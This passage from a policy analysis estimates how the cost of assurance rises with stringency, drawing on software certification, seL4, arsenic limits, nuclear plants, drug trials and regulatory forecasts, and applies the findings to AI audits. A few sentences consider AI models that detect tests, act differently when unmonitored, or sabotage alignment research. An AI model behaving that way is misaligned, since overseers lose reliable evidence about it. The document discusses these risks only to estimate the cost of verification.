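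For hardware, operators can check whether the higher level reduces failures. A company with 1,000 pairs of these valves would expect about 20 faults a year in individual valves and about one that disables both valves of a pair, and it could compare those figures with several years of maintenance records. Duplicating software doesn't give the same protection, because a second copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the first. For software, IEC 61508 recommends more demanding methods at each higher level, but nobody has shown that these methods reduce failures tenfold.

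### The seL4 kernel

In the cases so far, developers mostly reached higher levels by doing more of the same work. The developers of seL4 used a different method. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) describes a computer-checked mathematical proof that the kernel's code does what its specification requires. The proof covers every possible input, whereas testers can only try a sample. The researchers later extended it to the binary code that the processor runs and to the enforcement of access rights.

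Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, puts the total effort at about 25 person-years, including new research and tools, and thinks repeating the work would take fewer than 10. *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on the blog microkerneldude by one of the kernel's developers, gives a cost of less than $400 per line, excluding the one-off tools. According to the post, Pistachio, an earlier kernel built without a proof by a similar university team, cost between a third and half as much.

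| | Cost per line | Cost for 8,700 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Similar kernel without a proof | $130–200 | $1.2–1.7 million |
| seL4, without one-off tools | Under $400 | Under $3.5 million |
| Conventional EAL6, by rule of thumb | $1,000 | $8.7 million |

On these figures, the proof added $200 to $270 per line to the cost of a good kernel, while conventional certification at EAL6 would have added $800 to $870. Trustworthy Systems argues that the conventional process would also have given less assurance. An analyst extrapolating from conventional certification would therefore have expected a kernel with a proof to cost more than $1,000 a line, over two and a half times the actual figure.

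The comparison comes from people with an interest in the result. The $1,000 figure is a rule of thumb that Heiser attributes to Green Hills, a company that sells a rival system, and it includes the cost of evaluation and certification, which the seL4 figure leaves out. With all the research included, seL4 is cheaper than $8.7 million only if a person-year costs less than $348,000. If repeating the work took 10 person-years, it would be cheaper as long as a person-year cost less than $870,000.

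The proof is a much stronger reason than a certificate to expect fewer failures, because it rules out every departure of the code from the specification. It still assumes that the hardware works and that the specification requires the right things. Klein and colleagues also designed the kernel to make the proof tractable, and 8,700 lines is very small for software, so their success is little evidence of what it would cost to prove a large existing program correct.

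### What carries over to AI

All these methods compare a product with a written description of what it should do, but frontier models have no such description for most of their behaviour. Patel explains that a Common Criteria profile turns each claim into a list, such as the encryption methods a device supports, and the evaluator checks each entry. A trained model's behaviour is a learned function that nobody can list like this, and it is unclear what a requirement for such a component should state.

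The coverage tests of DO-178C also reveal little about a language model. The model runs on a fairly small program that does the same kind of arithmetic on every request, so a few prompts might exercise nearly every statement in the code. The model's behavior depends mostly on billions of learned numbers, which those tests do not examine. Mathematical proof also requires a specification. Researchers could in principle prove that the program does its arithmetic correctly, but nobody has a formal definition of "does not help anyone build a weapon" to prove the model against.

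Certification also depends on the product staying the same. A Common Criteria certificate covers one version in one configuration, so an operator who installs a security patch may no longer be running the certified version. Frequent releases make this problem much worse for AI. If a vendor sells a product unchanged for five years, an EAL4 evaluation at $525,000 costs $105,000 a year. A developer that releases five versions a year and pays for a full evaluation of each would spend $2.6 million a year, 25 times as much for the same level. If each evaluation took one to two years, the developer would also have released five to ten newer versions by the time it ended. Patel suggests certifying the process that produces new versions, or a small stable core, but adds that no scheme has a workable way to do either.

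The methods do suit the conventional parts of an AI system. The software that controls access to model weights, the equipment that records how a company uses its chips, and the switch that cuts a model off from the internet can all be small, change slowly and have written specifications. AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on monitoring equipment that outsiders can trust, and a proof like seL4's could make that equipment more trustworthy at a known price, though it would not cover how the model itself behaves.

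The cost ratios are harder to transfer. The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 resembles those between the lower Common Criteria levels, since it mostly adds documents, access and checks. A doubling of cost is a reasonable first guess for this step, but little more than that. At AAL-3, auditors would need to monitor systems that developers did not design to be monitored. The jump in cost above EAL4 suggests that adding monitoring later would be expensive, and that developers could save money by planning for it in their next data centres and training systems.

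Staffing may limit AI audits as much as money does. The American scheme had about 20 products under evaluation in 2002 and 142 in early 2006, while it lost about ten of the validators who reviewed the laboratories' work in one year. New validators took 12 to 24 months to train. A regulator who requires audits before there are enough reviewers will probably face similar queues.

Regulators can cheaply avoid the scheme's failure to collect evidence. GAO recommended that the scheme consider publishing summary figures on flaws and fixes, which need not reveal any vendor's secrets. If AI auditors had to report how many serious problems they found at each level, and how many were discovered later, a regulator could eventually see whether AAL-2 audits find enough additional problems to justify their price.

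## Reading cost curves from drinking water, nuclear power, medicines and other safety rules

A certification fee is what one vendor pays. In other sectors, regulators have estimated what several levels of strictness would cost a whole industry, or an industry's costs have risen for decades as rules tightened. Stringency has no common unit across these sectors. This section uses a halving of the permitted concentration for drinking water and one more phase of trials for medicines. The nuclear figures track costs over time, and they are harder to read as a cost curve because many things besides the rules changed in those years.

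### Arsenic in drinking water

In January 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowered the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 micrograms per litre to 10. The law required the agency to weigh costs against benefits, and EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2001) gives both for four possible limits. Arsenic causes several cancers, but the agency could count only bladder and lung cancers. It valued each death avoided at $6.1 million. There was no estimate of what people would pay to avoid a non-fatal cancer, so the agency used the figure for chronic bronchitis, $607,000 per case. The ranges in the table reflect uncertainty about how dangerous low doses are.

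| Limit (micrograms per litre) | Total cost | Total benefit | Marginal cost | Marginal benefit | Marginal cost per cancer case avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66.8 | 66.2–75.3 | 66.8 | 66.2–75.3 | 3.4–3.5 |
| 10 | 180.4 | 139.6–197.7 | 113.6 | 73.4–122.4 | 3.2–6.2 |
| 5 | 414.8 | 191.1–355.6 | 234.4 | 51.5–157.9 | 5.3–17.1 |
| 3 | 697.8 | 213.8–490.9 | 283.0 | 22.7–135.3 | 7.4–46.4 |

Costs and benefits are yearly, in millions of 1999 dollars. Costs are discounted at 3 percent. The first step starts from the old limit of 50.

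Marginal cost rises at every step, whether it is measured per halving of the limit or per microgram removed from it, so the curve is convex in both units. The two measures differ because the steps are not the same size. Going from 50 to 20 micrograms is about 1.3 halvings, while going from 5 to 3 is only about 0.7. Per halving, the four steps cost $51 million, $114 million, $234 million and $384 million, which is about an eightfold rise. Per microgram, they cost $2 million, $11 million, $47 million and $142 million, which is more than a sixtyfold rise.

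The average cost per cancer case avoided understates this rise. At a limit of 3, the average is between $5.0 million and $12.2 million, but the last step down to that limit costs between $7.4 million and $46.4 million per case avoided.

The total cost rises mainly because a stricter limit requires more water systems to treat their water. EPA expected only 3,433 of roughly 74,000 systems to need treatment at a limit of 10. The number of households served by systems that need treatment grows from about 3 million at a limit of 10 to about 11 million at a limit of 3. The average yearly cost for each of these households rises less, from $24 at a limit of 20 to $41 at a limit of 3. Most of the systems added by a stricter limit have to remove only a little arsenic.

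The national curve is therefore the sum of thousands of local ones. A town pays almost nothing until the limit falls below the level already in its water, and then it has to buy a treatment plant. These jumps come at different limits in different towns, so the total rises smoothly. The cost per household depends heavily on the town's population, because a plant has large fixed costs. At a limit of 10, treatment costs $327 a year per household in systems that serve fewer than 100 people, and less than a dollar in those that serve more than a million.

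### Which limits the benefits could justify

On EPA's upper estimate of the benefits, the step from 20 to 10 is worth more than it costs ($122.4 million against $113.6 million), but the step from 10 to 5 is worth less than it costs. On the lower estimate, even the step to 20 costs slightly more than it is worth. At a 7 percent discount rate, the cost of the step to 10 rises to $129.1 million, more than even the upper estimate of its benefits.

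The agency considered 3 the strictest feasible limit and had proposed 5 in June 2000, but it settled on 10. It argued that the rule would also reduce harms it could not put a price on, including skin cancer and heart disease. The same reasoning would have supported a limit of 5 if those extra benefits were worth at least $76.5 million a year on the upper estimate of the cancer benefits, or $183 million on the lower one, but nobody knew whether they were.

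*The Arithmetic of Arsenic* (Sunstein, 2001) argues that the true range was wider still. On assumptions Sunstein considers reasonable, the rule would save between 0 and 112 lives a year, with benefits worth between nothing and $560 million, which is about three times the rule's cost. He concludes that there was "no obviously right decision", and that courts should have upheld either the limit of 10 or a much less stringent one.

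Much of the uncertainty comes from extrapolation. The main evidence was cancer among people in rural Taiwan whose water contained far more arsenic than most Americans drink, so scientists had to guess how risk falls at lower doses. Sunstein quotes a toxicology textbook in which several models fit the same data but differ 70,000-fold in the risk they predict at low doses. When the cancers would appear is also uncertain. If they appear 20 years after exposure and the agency discounts at 7 percent, the value of the deaths avoided at a limit of 10 falls from at least $130 million a year to between $34 million and $48 million.

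The Cato Institute's *Costly Benefit* treats the arsenic rule as an apparent net loss, with about $200 million in costs and $170 million in benefits. Sinden's *Cass Sunstein's Cost-Benefit Lite* argues that results this indeterminate undermine the practical case for cost-benefit analysis. Sunstein thinks the analysis is still worth doing because it shows where reasonable people can disagree. The new Bush administration delayed the rule and, according to EPA's *Drinking Water Arsenic Rule History*, had three expert panels review it, but the limit of 10 stayed in place.

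The cost estimates were less uncertain than the benefit estimates, but people disputed them too. The Congressional Research Service's *Arsenic in Drinking Water* reports that many utilities believed the cost estimates were far too low. However, *National Primary Drinking Water Regulation for Arsenic* (2014), a retrospective check on limited data, found that the agency had mostly overestimated capital costs.

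An AI regulator will probably be in a similar position, knowing roughly what each step costs but much less about what it prevents. AI has no equivalent of the Taiwanese data, because nobody has observed how often advanced models cause catastrophes under any level of regulation.

### Nuclear power and the share due to safety rules

American nuclear plants are the usual example of safety rules that made a technology unaffordable. Their costs clearly rose. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, cite a survey in which plants begun after 1970 exceeded their expected construction costs, before interest, by 241 percent on average. In their own data on 107 plants, costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Repeating a design did not lower costs. Three of the four most used standard designs had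 their cheapest plant at the very start.

It is much less clear how much of this is due to safety rules. Between 1976 and 1987, indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72 percent of the cost increase for one common type of plant. The explanation given in a government cost database in 1988 mixes regulation with management. New codes appeared quickly, designers changed their plans during construction, crews had to redo work, managers worried about inspections, and morale fell. Each of these problems made the others worse, so it is hard to separate out the share of the cost that the rules caused.

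Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down the cost in more detail for one part of the plant, the containment building, which is the airtight steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30 percent of the increase to inspectors and other safety staff who interrupted or slowed the work, roughly another 30 percent to research and redesign, and the remaining 40 percent or so to falling productivity that no safety rule directly required. At six plants, for example, craft workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, and missing materials and tools accounted for 27 percent of the lost time.

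The 30 percent is a low estimate of the cost of safety, because the redesign was also partly for safety. A newer type of reactor can cool itself in an emergency without its operators, but it needs a free-standing steel shell, which by 2017 was five times as thick as the steel in the 1987 design. Counting the whole redesign as a safety cost raises the share to about 60 percent, though some of the redesign was meant to simplify construction. The containment building accounts for only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost, so the breakdown may not hold for the rest of the plant.

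Quality assurance added 23 percent to the cost of nuclear concrete and 41 percent to the cost of steel. These premiums alone could not double the cost of a building, which also suggests that stopping, waiting and redoing work cost more than the extra proof of quality.

In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) compiled costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. They found that costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and fell in South Korea. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. If so, strict safety rules do not have to lead to cost increases like those in the United States, provided that South Korea's rules were comparably strict, which the paper does not measure.

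Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that the comparison was misleading because it included early experimental and demonstration reactors and used overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it could be built in one night. Overnight cost leaves out interest, and therefore much of the cost of delay. Suppose two plants each have an overnight cost of $5 billion, borrowed evenly over the construction period at 7 percent. If one takes five years to build, it ends up costing about $6 billion. If the other takes ten, it costs more than $7 billion. The Korean figures are also hard to check. Eash-Gates and colleagues note that independently verified cost data from China, Japan and South Korea are largely missing.

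Even with these doubts, the nuclear record suggests that a safety requirement costs more when it is introduced during construction. Builders who know about it before they start pay only for the work needed to meet it. If regulators add it halfway through, builders also have to pay for demolition, idle crews and a new design. This strengthens the case for designing AI data centres for audits from the start.

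### Drug trials

Drug regulators demand evidence in phases. In phase 1, researchers usually look for a safe dose in a few dozen people. In phase 2, they look for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients, and in phase 3 they test the drug on hundreds or thousands. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, estimated the cost of each phase from confidential data on 106 drugs at ten companies.

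| Phase | Average cost per drug that enters it, $ million | Chance of moving on | Expected cost per drug that starts phase 1, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.3 | 60% | 25.3 |
| 2 | 58.6 | 36% | 34.9 |
| 3 | 255.4 | 62% | 54.0 |

For a drug that goes through all three phases, phase 3 costs ten times as much as phase 1. But only about one drug in five reaches phase 3, so when a company starts phase 1, the expected cost of phase 3 is $54 million, about twice the cost of phase 1. Putting the cheap tests first makes the curve much less steep for the industry as a whole, because companies run the expensive tests only on products that have passed the cheap ones.

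AI developers can order their tests in the same way, but they would probably save less. A drug company usually abandons a drug that fails a test, but an AI developer will usually retrain the model or add a safeguard and try again, so most models eventually reach the expensive tests.

The number of patients explains much of the difference in cost between trials. *Variation in the estimated costs of pivotal clinical benefit trials* (Moore and colleagues, 2020) estimated the cost of 225 trials that supported 101 newly approved drugs. The median trial cost $48 million, and the median cost per patient was about $41,400. The number of patients, which ranged from 4 to 8,442, affected cost most, followed by the number of clinic visits.

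The formula for the number of tests needed to compare two AI models also gives the number of patients needed in a drug trial. Suppose 10 percent of untreated patients have a heart attack and a drug lowers this to 8 percent. With the same error rates as before, the trial needs about 2,800 patients in each group. At $41,400 per patient, it costs about $230 million. If the drug lowers the rate only to 9 percent, the trial needs four times as many patients and costs about $920 million.

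The larger trial also takes longer. If 100 hospitals each enrol two suitable patients a month, the company finds the 5,600 patients for the first trial in 28 months, but it needs more than nine years to find the 22,200 for the second. It can bring in more hospitals, but many diseases are too rare for that to help much. The delay adds to the cost of developing a drug. DiMasi and colleagues estimate that companies spend $1.4 billion per approved drug, including the failures. Adding the return that investors could have earned elsewhere in the meantime brings the total to $2.6 billion, so waiting accounts for about 45 percent of it. Their research centre receives money from drug companies, and other researchers have arrived at lower totals.

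Most AI tests avoid the recruitment problem, but studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous still need to recruit people. The laboratory study priced earlier had 60 volunteers and cost $384,000. If half the volunteers use the model and about half of the people without it would succeed anyway, a study of that size can reliably detect only a rise of about 32 percentage points or more in the success rate. Detecting a rise of 16 points would take 240 volunteers, the time to find them, and about $1.5 million.

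### Whether regulators take the cheapest measures first

People do not always adopt the cheapest life-saving measures first. The best-known evidence is *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams and colleagues, 1995), which converted published estimates for 587 measures, from vaccinations to limits on industrial chemicals, to a cost per year of life saved. Some measures saved money, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved, over 200,000 times the median of $42,000.

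| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical treatment and prevention | $19,000 |
| Prevention of injuries | $48,000 |
| Control of toxic substances | $2.8 million |

Hospitals, road safety officials and environmental agencies work under different laws and budgets, and none of them can move money to another's cheaper measures. As a result, some measures that cost millions for each year of life saved go ahead while cheaper ones remain undone. A single planner ranking all these measures would fund the cheaper ones first. In a follow-up on 185 of the measures, Tengs and Graham (1996) estimated that the money Americans already spent on them could save about 60,000 more lives a year if it went to the most cost-effective ones.

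The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling objected that many of the environmental rules in these data never took effect, which weakens the evidence considerably. If regulators rejected a measure that would have cost billions per year of life saved, they were following the cheapest-first principle. The estimates also come from many analysts with different methods, which probably widens the spread. The data still suggest that cheap measures often go unused, but they are a poor guide to how far the rules in force depart from the cheapest-first principle.

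AI rules may be just as disorderly, because legislators have written them one at a time and nobody has ranked them by the risk they remove per dollar. An analyst who extrapolates from the costs of existing rules could therefore overestimate the cost of the next one if a cheap measure is still available. Pricing each candidate measure separately is safer.

### Four shapes of cost curve

These sectors show four different patterns, and each resembles a different part of AI assurance.

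| Shape | Where it appears | Closest part of AI assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth and convex | Arsenic limits for the whole country | Tests for ever rarer failures |
| Stepped | Phases of drug trials | Successive grades of audit |
| Flat, then vertical | Arsenic limits for a system that already treats its water | Evidence that a model is not deceiving its testers |
| Driven by delay | Reactor construction, recruitment of patients | Approval and waiting periods |

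The costs of arsenic limits and of testing rise at similar rates, but for unrelated reasons. Under the rule of three, each halving of the failure rate costs twice as much as the one before. The cost per halving of the arsenic limit also roughly doubles over the first three steps, from $51 million to $114 million to $234 million. Arsenic costs rise because more towns need treatment, while testing costs rise because rarer failures take more tests to rule out. The arsenic curve is smooth only because it adds up thousands of water systems. The total cost of a rule covering five or ten frontier developers would jump whenever a stricter level forced one of them to change what it does.

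Audit grades resemble trial phases because each one is a new project with its own staff, access and duration. Half a phase 3 trial would not provide half the assurance, and neither would half of the secure facility that AAL-3 requires. Their purposes are less alike, because researchers use each trial phase to answer different questions about the same molecule, while auditors at higher grades investigate similar questions but rely less on the company's word. An AI model, unlike the molecule, may also change before the next audit begins.

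For a town that already treats its water, a stricter limit may add little to the bill until it approaches 3 micrograms per litre. EPA did not consider any lower limit feasible, so the cost of compliance below that point is effectively unlimited. The cost of evidence about deception could rise in the same way, because no number of tests is enough once a model detects them all. The household averages support this curve only imperfectly, because they cover a different group of water systems at each limit. The point where the curve turns vertical also depends on current methods, and nobody knows where it is for AI.

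Delay matters most when expensive assets sit idle awaiting approval. Half-built reactors did, and so would a finished model that had to wait 60 to 90 days before its developer could use it to build a successor. But a reactor earns nothing until it is complete, while an AI company can keep selling its existing models and use its chips for other work. Delay could therefore cost much less for AI than for nuclear power, unless competitors release better models in the meantime.

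## Adjusting the estimate for costs that fall or rise over time

A cost curve shows costs at one point in time, but rules often take effect years after the estimate. The audits that Illinois requires, for example, begin in 2028. By then auditors will probably have better tools, but they will also face more capable models. An analyst therefore needs to forecast both how far the price of a given level of assurance will fall and how much more assurance newer models will need. The unit of stringency here is the amount of pollution or exposure removed for past rules and, for AI, mostly a tenfold cut in the permitted failure rate.

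### How accurate earlier forecasts were

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared cost estimates made before a rule took effect (ex ante) with those made afterwards (ex post) for 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of only three. They did better on the cost per unit of reduction, such as dollars per ton of a pollutant. For rules from the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), estimates of unit cost were often accurate, and overestimates were about as common as underestimates.

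The two results can differ because a rule that achieves less than expected may also cost less than expected. The table adapts an example from the 1999 version of the paper, in which 100 factories must each cut emissions from 100 units a day to 25, at a cost of $200,000 per factory.

| What happens | Total cost | Units removed | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast is right | $20 million | 7,500 | $2,667 |
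| Each factory complies for half the price | $10 million | 7,500 | $1,333 |
| Half the factories ignore the rule | $10 million | 3,750 | $2,667 |
| Factories emitted only 50 units to begin with | $20 million | 2,500 | $8,000 |

The second and third outcomes have the same total cost, but compliance becomes cheaper only in the second. OSHA's 1976 coke oven standard is an example of the third. Industry spent far less than the agency had predicted, mainly because many firms did not fully comply. OSHA's lead standard also cost less than forecast. Employers gave workers protective gear instead of installing the equipment the agency had in mind, and lead levels were still above the limit in 1994.

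If the Illinois audits turn out to be cheap, an analyst should find out what the auditors did before concluding that earlier estimates were too high, because an audit that skips tests of the model costs less but also provides less assurance.

Later reviews give weaker support for a general tendency to overestimate. In 2012 the EPA published interim results from case studies of its own rules, which seemed to show that it had overestimated costs. The AGC, a construction trade association, disagreed in *EPA Critiques Its Estimated Rulemaking Cost Calculations* (2012), saying that its experience over the previous decade was the exact opposite. When EPA (2014) published four of the case studies, it reported that a shortage of cost data had often limited them. Even with hindsight, the agency had trouble separating what firms spent because of a rule from what they would have spent anyway.

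Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, summarises 34 newer comparisons covering 24 regulations and finds only a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. One of the exceptions was a large underestimate for an EPA rule that required fuel suppliers to use growing amounts of biofuel and let them trade credits for it. In 2013 the credits cost up to 15 times what the agency had predicted. Speculation probably explains some of the difference, but the agency had also assumed that advanced biofuels and the equipment to distribute them would be ready sooner than they were. A rule that set a date for AAL-3 or AAL-4 would run a similar risk, because the methods needed to meet it might not be ready by then.

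### Sulphur dioxide, the standard example

A well-known overestimate concerns the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. In 1990 Congress limited total emissions from power plants and let the plants trade permits. A plant that can cut emissions cheaply sells its spare permits to one that cannot, so the permit price roughly equals the cost of removing the last ton. Industry had predicted costs as high as $1,500 a ton. According to Harrington and colleagues, permits sold for $75 in 1997 and about $150 in early 1999.

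Part of the gap exists because the two figures aren't directly comparable. The $1,500 figure was the top of the industry's range, while the permit price is a marginal cost that excludes much of what plants had already spent on equipment. The government predicted the total cost of the programme's first phase about correctly, but overestimated the total for the second.

Technology did improve. Forecasters had assumed that scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from a plant's exhaust, would catch 80 to 85 percent of the gas and work 85 percent of the time. They actually caught about 95 percent and worked more than 95 percent of the time, so a scrubber removed about 90 percent of a plant's sulphur dioxide instead of about 70 percent. This lowers its cost per ton by a little over a fifth, which cannot alone explain a tenfold difference. Engineers also discovered that older boilers could burn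 a mixture with 40 percent low-sulphur coal, whereas forecasters had assumed 5 percent.

Another part of the saving came from changes unrelated to the rule. Railway deregulation made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport, and this and other outside changes would have cut emissions by about two million tons without the rule. Forecasters had set the baseline for emissions too high, so they overestimated how much plants would need to cut.

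Trading did not always lead to the cheapest result, either. Morgenstern describes a study of 2002 which found that almost a quarter of the generating units were not using their cheapest way to comply, because of state politics and institutions. Trading also moved emissions towards the more densely populated eastern states, where each ton did more harm. Although the price of a ton had fallen, health damage that year was several billion dollars higher than it would have been if each plant had stayed within its own allocation.

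### Why forecasts tend to be too high

When a rule costs less to comply with than forecast, the usual explanation is an unexpected invention. Within a year of OSHA's 1974 rule on vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, a company was selling a process that made compliance much cheaper, and direct costs came to 20 to 25 percent of the forecast. Regulators find it hard to allow for such inventions because they often have to show that firms can meet a rule with existing technology. They therefore estimate costs using that technology, even if firms will later find something better.

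The phase-out of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, shows how much the date of a forecast matters. A 1986 estimate of the cost was too high. In 1988, after intensive research into substitutes, the EPA's new estimates were either about right or too low. Nobody could manufacture the main CFC substitute for car air conditioners commercially in 1986, but most new American cars with air conditioning have used it since 1991.

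Companies also have reasons to give regulators high cost estimates. A high estimate may weaken the rule, and working out the cheapest way to comply is a waste of money if the rule might still change. Companies complain when an official estimate is too low, but nobody has much reason to complain when it is too high, so regulators correct more of the low ones. Regulators may also soften a rule at the last minute without updating the cost estimate.

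Firms usually have an incentive to overstate the cost of a rule, but Harrington and colleagues note that a firm may welcome a rule that hurts its rivals more, and would then understate the cost. A large frontier developer that already employs a safety team could be in that position. The business groups that called the federal estimate of 5,000 hours far too low had the usual incentive to overstate.

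The way rules were selected for study makes all these samples unreliable as a guide to AI. Eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 version used trading or charges, although such rules are a tiny share of all regulation. Regulators had overestimated the costs of at least seven of the eight. Economists like these rules, and permit prices make them easier to study. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, add that power plants dominate the later studies because the plants report detailed data. Their review covers 28 studies of 13 EPA rules, only a few of which measured total cost.

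AI rules have no permit market and no public data on individual firms, so they resemble the rules that researchers rarely study. The evidence from past rules justifies a wide range around each AI cost estimate, but not cutting every estimate by a fixed percentage. The range should be wide because Fraas and colleagues found that, for nearly 70 percent of the rules they examined, firms complied in ways that differed substantially from what the EPA expected. They recommend deciding what data to collect at the time a rule is adopted. For AI audits, this could mean requiring auditors to record their hours from the first year.

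### Using AI to comply with AI rules

AI systems may do some of the compliance work themselves, which would lower the cost of any given level of assurance. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (Institute for Law and AI, January 2026), Cullen O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI systems will be able to do more of this work as they get better at office and technical tasks. These systems could test other models for dangerous abilities, attack them to find weaknesses, watch for incidents, write reports and train staff.

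O'Keefe and Frazier make three main exceptions. Some tasks need a person by definition, such as tests in which humans try to misuse a model. AI agents that work only on computers cannot guard a data centre. And no tool can shorten a waiting period fixed by law. The legal scholar Paul Ohm has argued that compliance costs will fall close to zero, but O'Keefe and Frazier expect them to fall less.

The exceptions matter most at the strictest levels. In the earlier worked estimate for one large developer, the only cost of publication was staff time, while continuous oversight also needed secure rooms, monitoring equipment and a lot of computing. Suppose AI cuts the cost of writing reports by 90 percent and halves the work of auditors and the staff who help them, while the other costs stay the same.

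| $ million a year | Publication | Yearly audit | Continuous oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost before | 0.48 | 4.08 | 41.08 |
| Total cost after | 0.05 | 1.85 | 29.85 |
| Saving | 90% | 55% | 27% |
| Marginal cost before | 0.48 | 3.60 | 37.00 |
| Marginal cost after | 0.05 | 1.80 | 28.00 |

Every level becomes cheaper, but the curve becomes relatively steeper. The step to continuous oversight used to cost about ten times as much as the step before it, and now costs nearly 16 times as much. The percentages used here are invented, but the same thing will happen whenever AI saves a larger share of the cost at the lower levels than at the higher ones.

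If automation lowers the price of a test from $20 to $2, the $600,000 that could rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 can rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000,000 would still cost ten times as much, or $6 million.

### Delaying a duty until compliance is cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier propose that legislators use an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a duty until AI can do most of the compliance work at or below a set price. Their example is a law against exporting certain model weights without permission. It covers models that cost more than $10 million to train and make it much easier for someone without advanced biological training to engineer a pathogen. Experts now have to judge by hand whether a model does this, which could be too expensive for a smaller company.

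Under the trigger, the law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated tool could do the job. The tool would have to meet these conditions:

- It wrongly flags at most 1 percent of harmless models and misses at most 1 percent of dangerous ones.
- Every company the law covers can buy it on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model.
- It produces a summary that people can easily check.

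A trigger of this kind gives developers a reason to build compliance tools, because they know there will be a market for them. It also protects smaller firms from high costs, which a threshold based on training compute does only indirectly. In this example, though, the price limit applies only to finding out whether the law covers a model, so a company whose model is covered might still have to pay for better security.

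The accuracy condition may be harder to meet than the price condition. By the rule of three, showing that the tool misses fewer than 1 percent of dangerous models requires testing it on about 300 models already known to be dangerous, and it must identify all of them correctly. Only a handful of such models may exist. Testers could create variants of those few, but the variants would be too alike to count as independent tests.

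The most serious objection is that dangerous abilities may arrive before the tools that make compliance cheap. O'Keefe and Frazier concede this, and say that a trigger's appeal depends on whether a legislator worries more about regulating too early or too late. Suppose a dangerous ability appears in 2027 and a tool meets the trigger's conditions in 2029. The law would be inactive for the two years when people most needed it. A legislator could reduce this risk by adding a second trigger, so that the duty begins when compliance becomes cheap or when a model first shows the dangerous ability, whichever comes sooner.

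With an escape hatch, by contrast, the duty applies from the start, but the regulator can relax it if costs turn out to be much higher than expected. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) notes that such provisions are not unusual, and recommends letting firms choose how to comply so that a rule can cope better with surprises. A bad forecast means that firms pay too much for a while under an escape hatch, but it can leave the public unprotected under an automatability trigger. The choice between them should depend on which mistake would do more harm.

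### Where costs have already fallen

At least one safeguard for AI models has already become much cheaper. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that screen conversations for attempts to get dangerous information, such as help with chemical weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of what is and is not allowed.

| | First version (2025) | Later version (2026) |
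|---|---|---|
| Extra computing to run the model | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Ordinary requests wrongly refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |

On the $5 billion computing bill from the earlier example, the first version would cost about $1.2 billion a year and the later one about $50 million. At a billion requests a day, wrongful refusals would fall from 3.8 million to 500,000. Much of the saving in computing comes from screening in two stages. A check that uses very little computing reads signals from inside the model during every conversation and sends only suspicious conversations to a filter that uses more.

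These are the developer's own figures for one kind of safeguard, and Anthropic may have measured the two versions on different traffic. They also cover only the cost of making a model safer. An outside auditor still has to test how often the filter fails, and a cheaper filter does not necessarily make that test cheaper.

Automated alignment research could lower costs at an earlier stage. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, and researchers are trying to have AI systems do part of this work for the next generation of models. The saving could be large for methods that do not exist yet. In the earlier example of a research programme, if AI systems raised the yearly chance of success from 10 to 50 percent on the same yearly budget, the programme would cost $160 million less on average.

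Research done by AI still has to be checked. AI systems can make quick progress when a computer can score each attempt, but an attempt may score well without solving the real problem. If the AI doing the research might be misaligned, an auditor also needs evidence that it has not sabotaged the work. Automation therefore moves part of the cost from doing research to verifying it, and the saving depends on how much cheaper verification is than the research itself.

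### What pushes costs up

More capable models need to be tested on longer tasks. Suppose evaluators prepare 500 tasks and pay a specialist $300 an hour to do each one first, to confirm that it is possible and measure how long it takes. If each task takes an hour, this costs $150,000. If a stronger model requires tasks that each take a 40-hour working week, the cost rises to $6 million. AI may help to write the tasks, but evaluators still need a person's result for comparison.

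Costs may also jump when a model gains a new ability, even if the rule stays the same, because a cheap argument for safety can stop working. A developer whose model cannot write working attack code only has to show that the model fails at the task. Once the model succeeds, the developer has to show that its safeguards stop people from misusing that ability, which requires tests against skilled attackers. If the model could also act against its developer's wishes, the developer needs evidence about how it behaves when there is no sign of monitoring, which is harder to get if the model can recognise tests.

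A more capable model is worth more to foreign governments, which makes it more likely to be the target of a top-priority operation. The developer may therefore have to move from RAND's SL3 towards SL5 to keep the risk of theft from rising. Attackers can also use AI, which offsets part of what defenders save through automation.

### When the cost of safety depends on capability

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* offers a way to think about these changes. The safety tax is the ratio of investment in making a technology safe to investment in making it more capable. Cotton-Barratt lets this ratio vary with capability, though people often talk about it as a fixed percentage. If C is the total investment in capability so far and S(C) is the total investment in safety needed at that point, the tax is S(C)/C.

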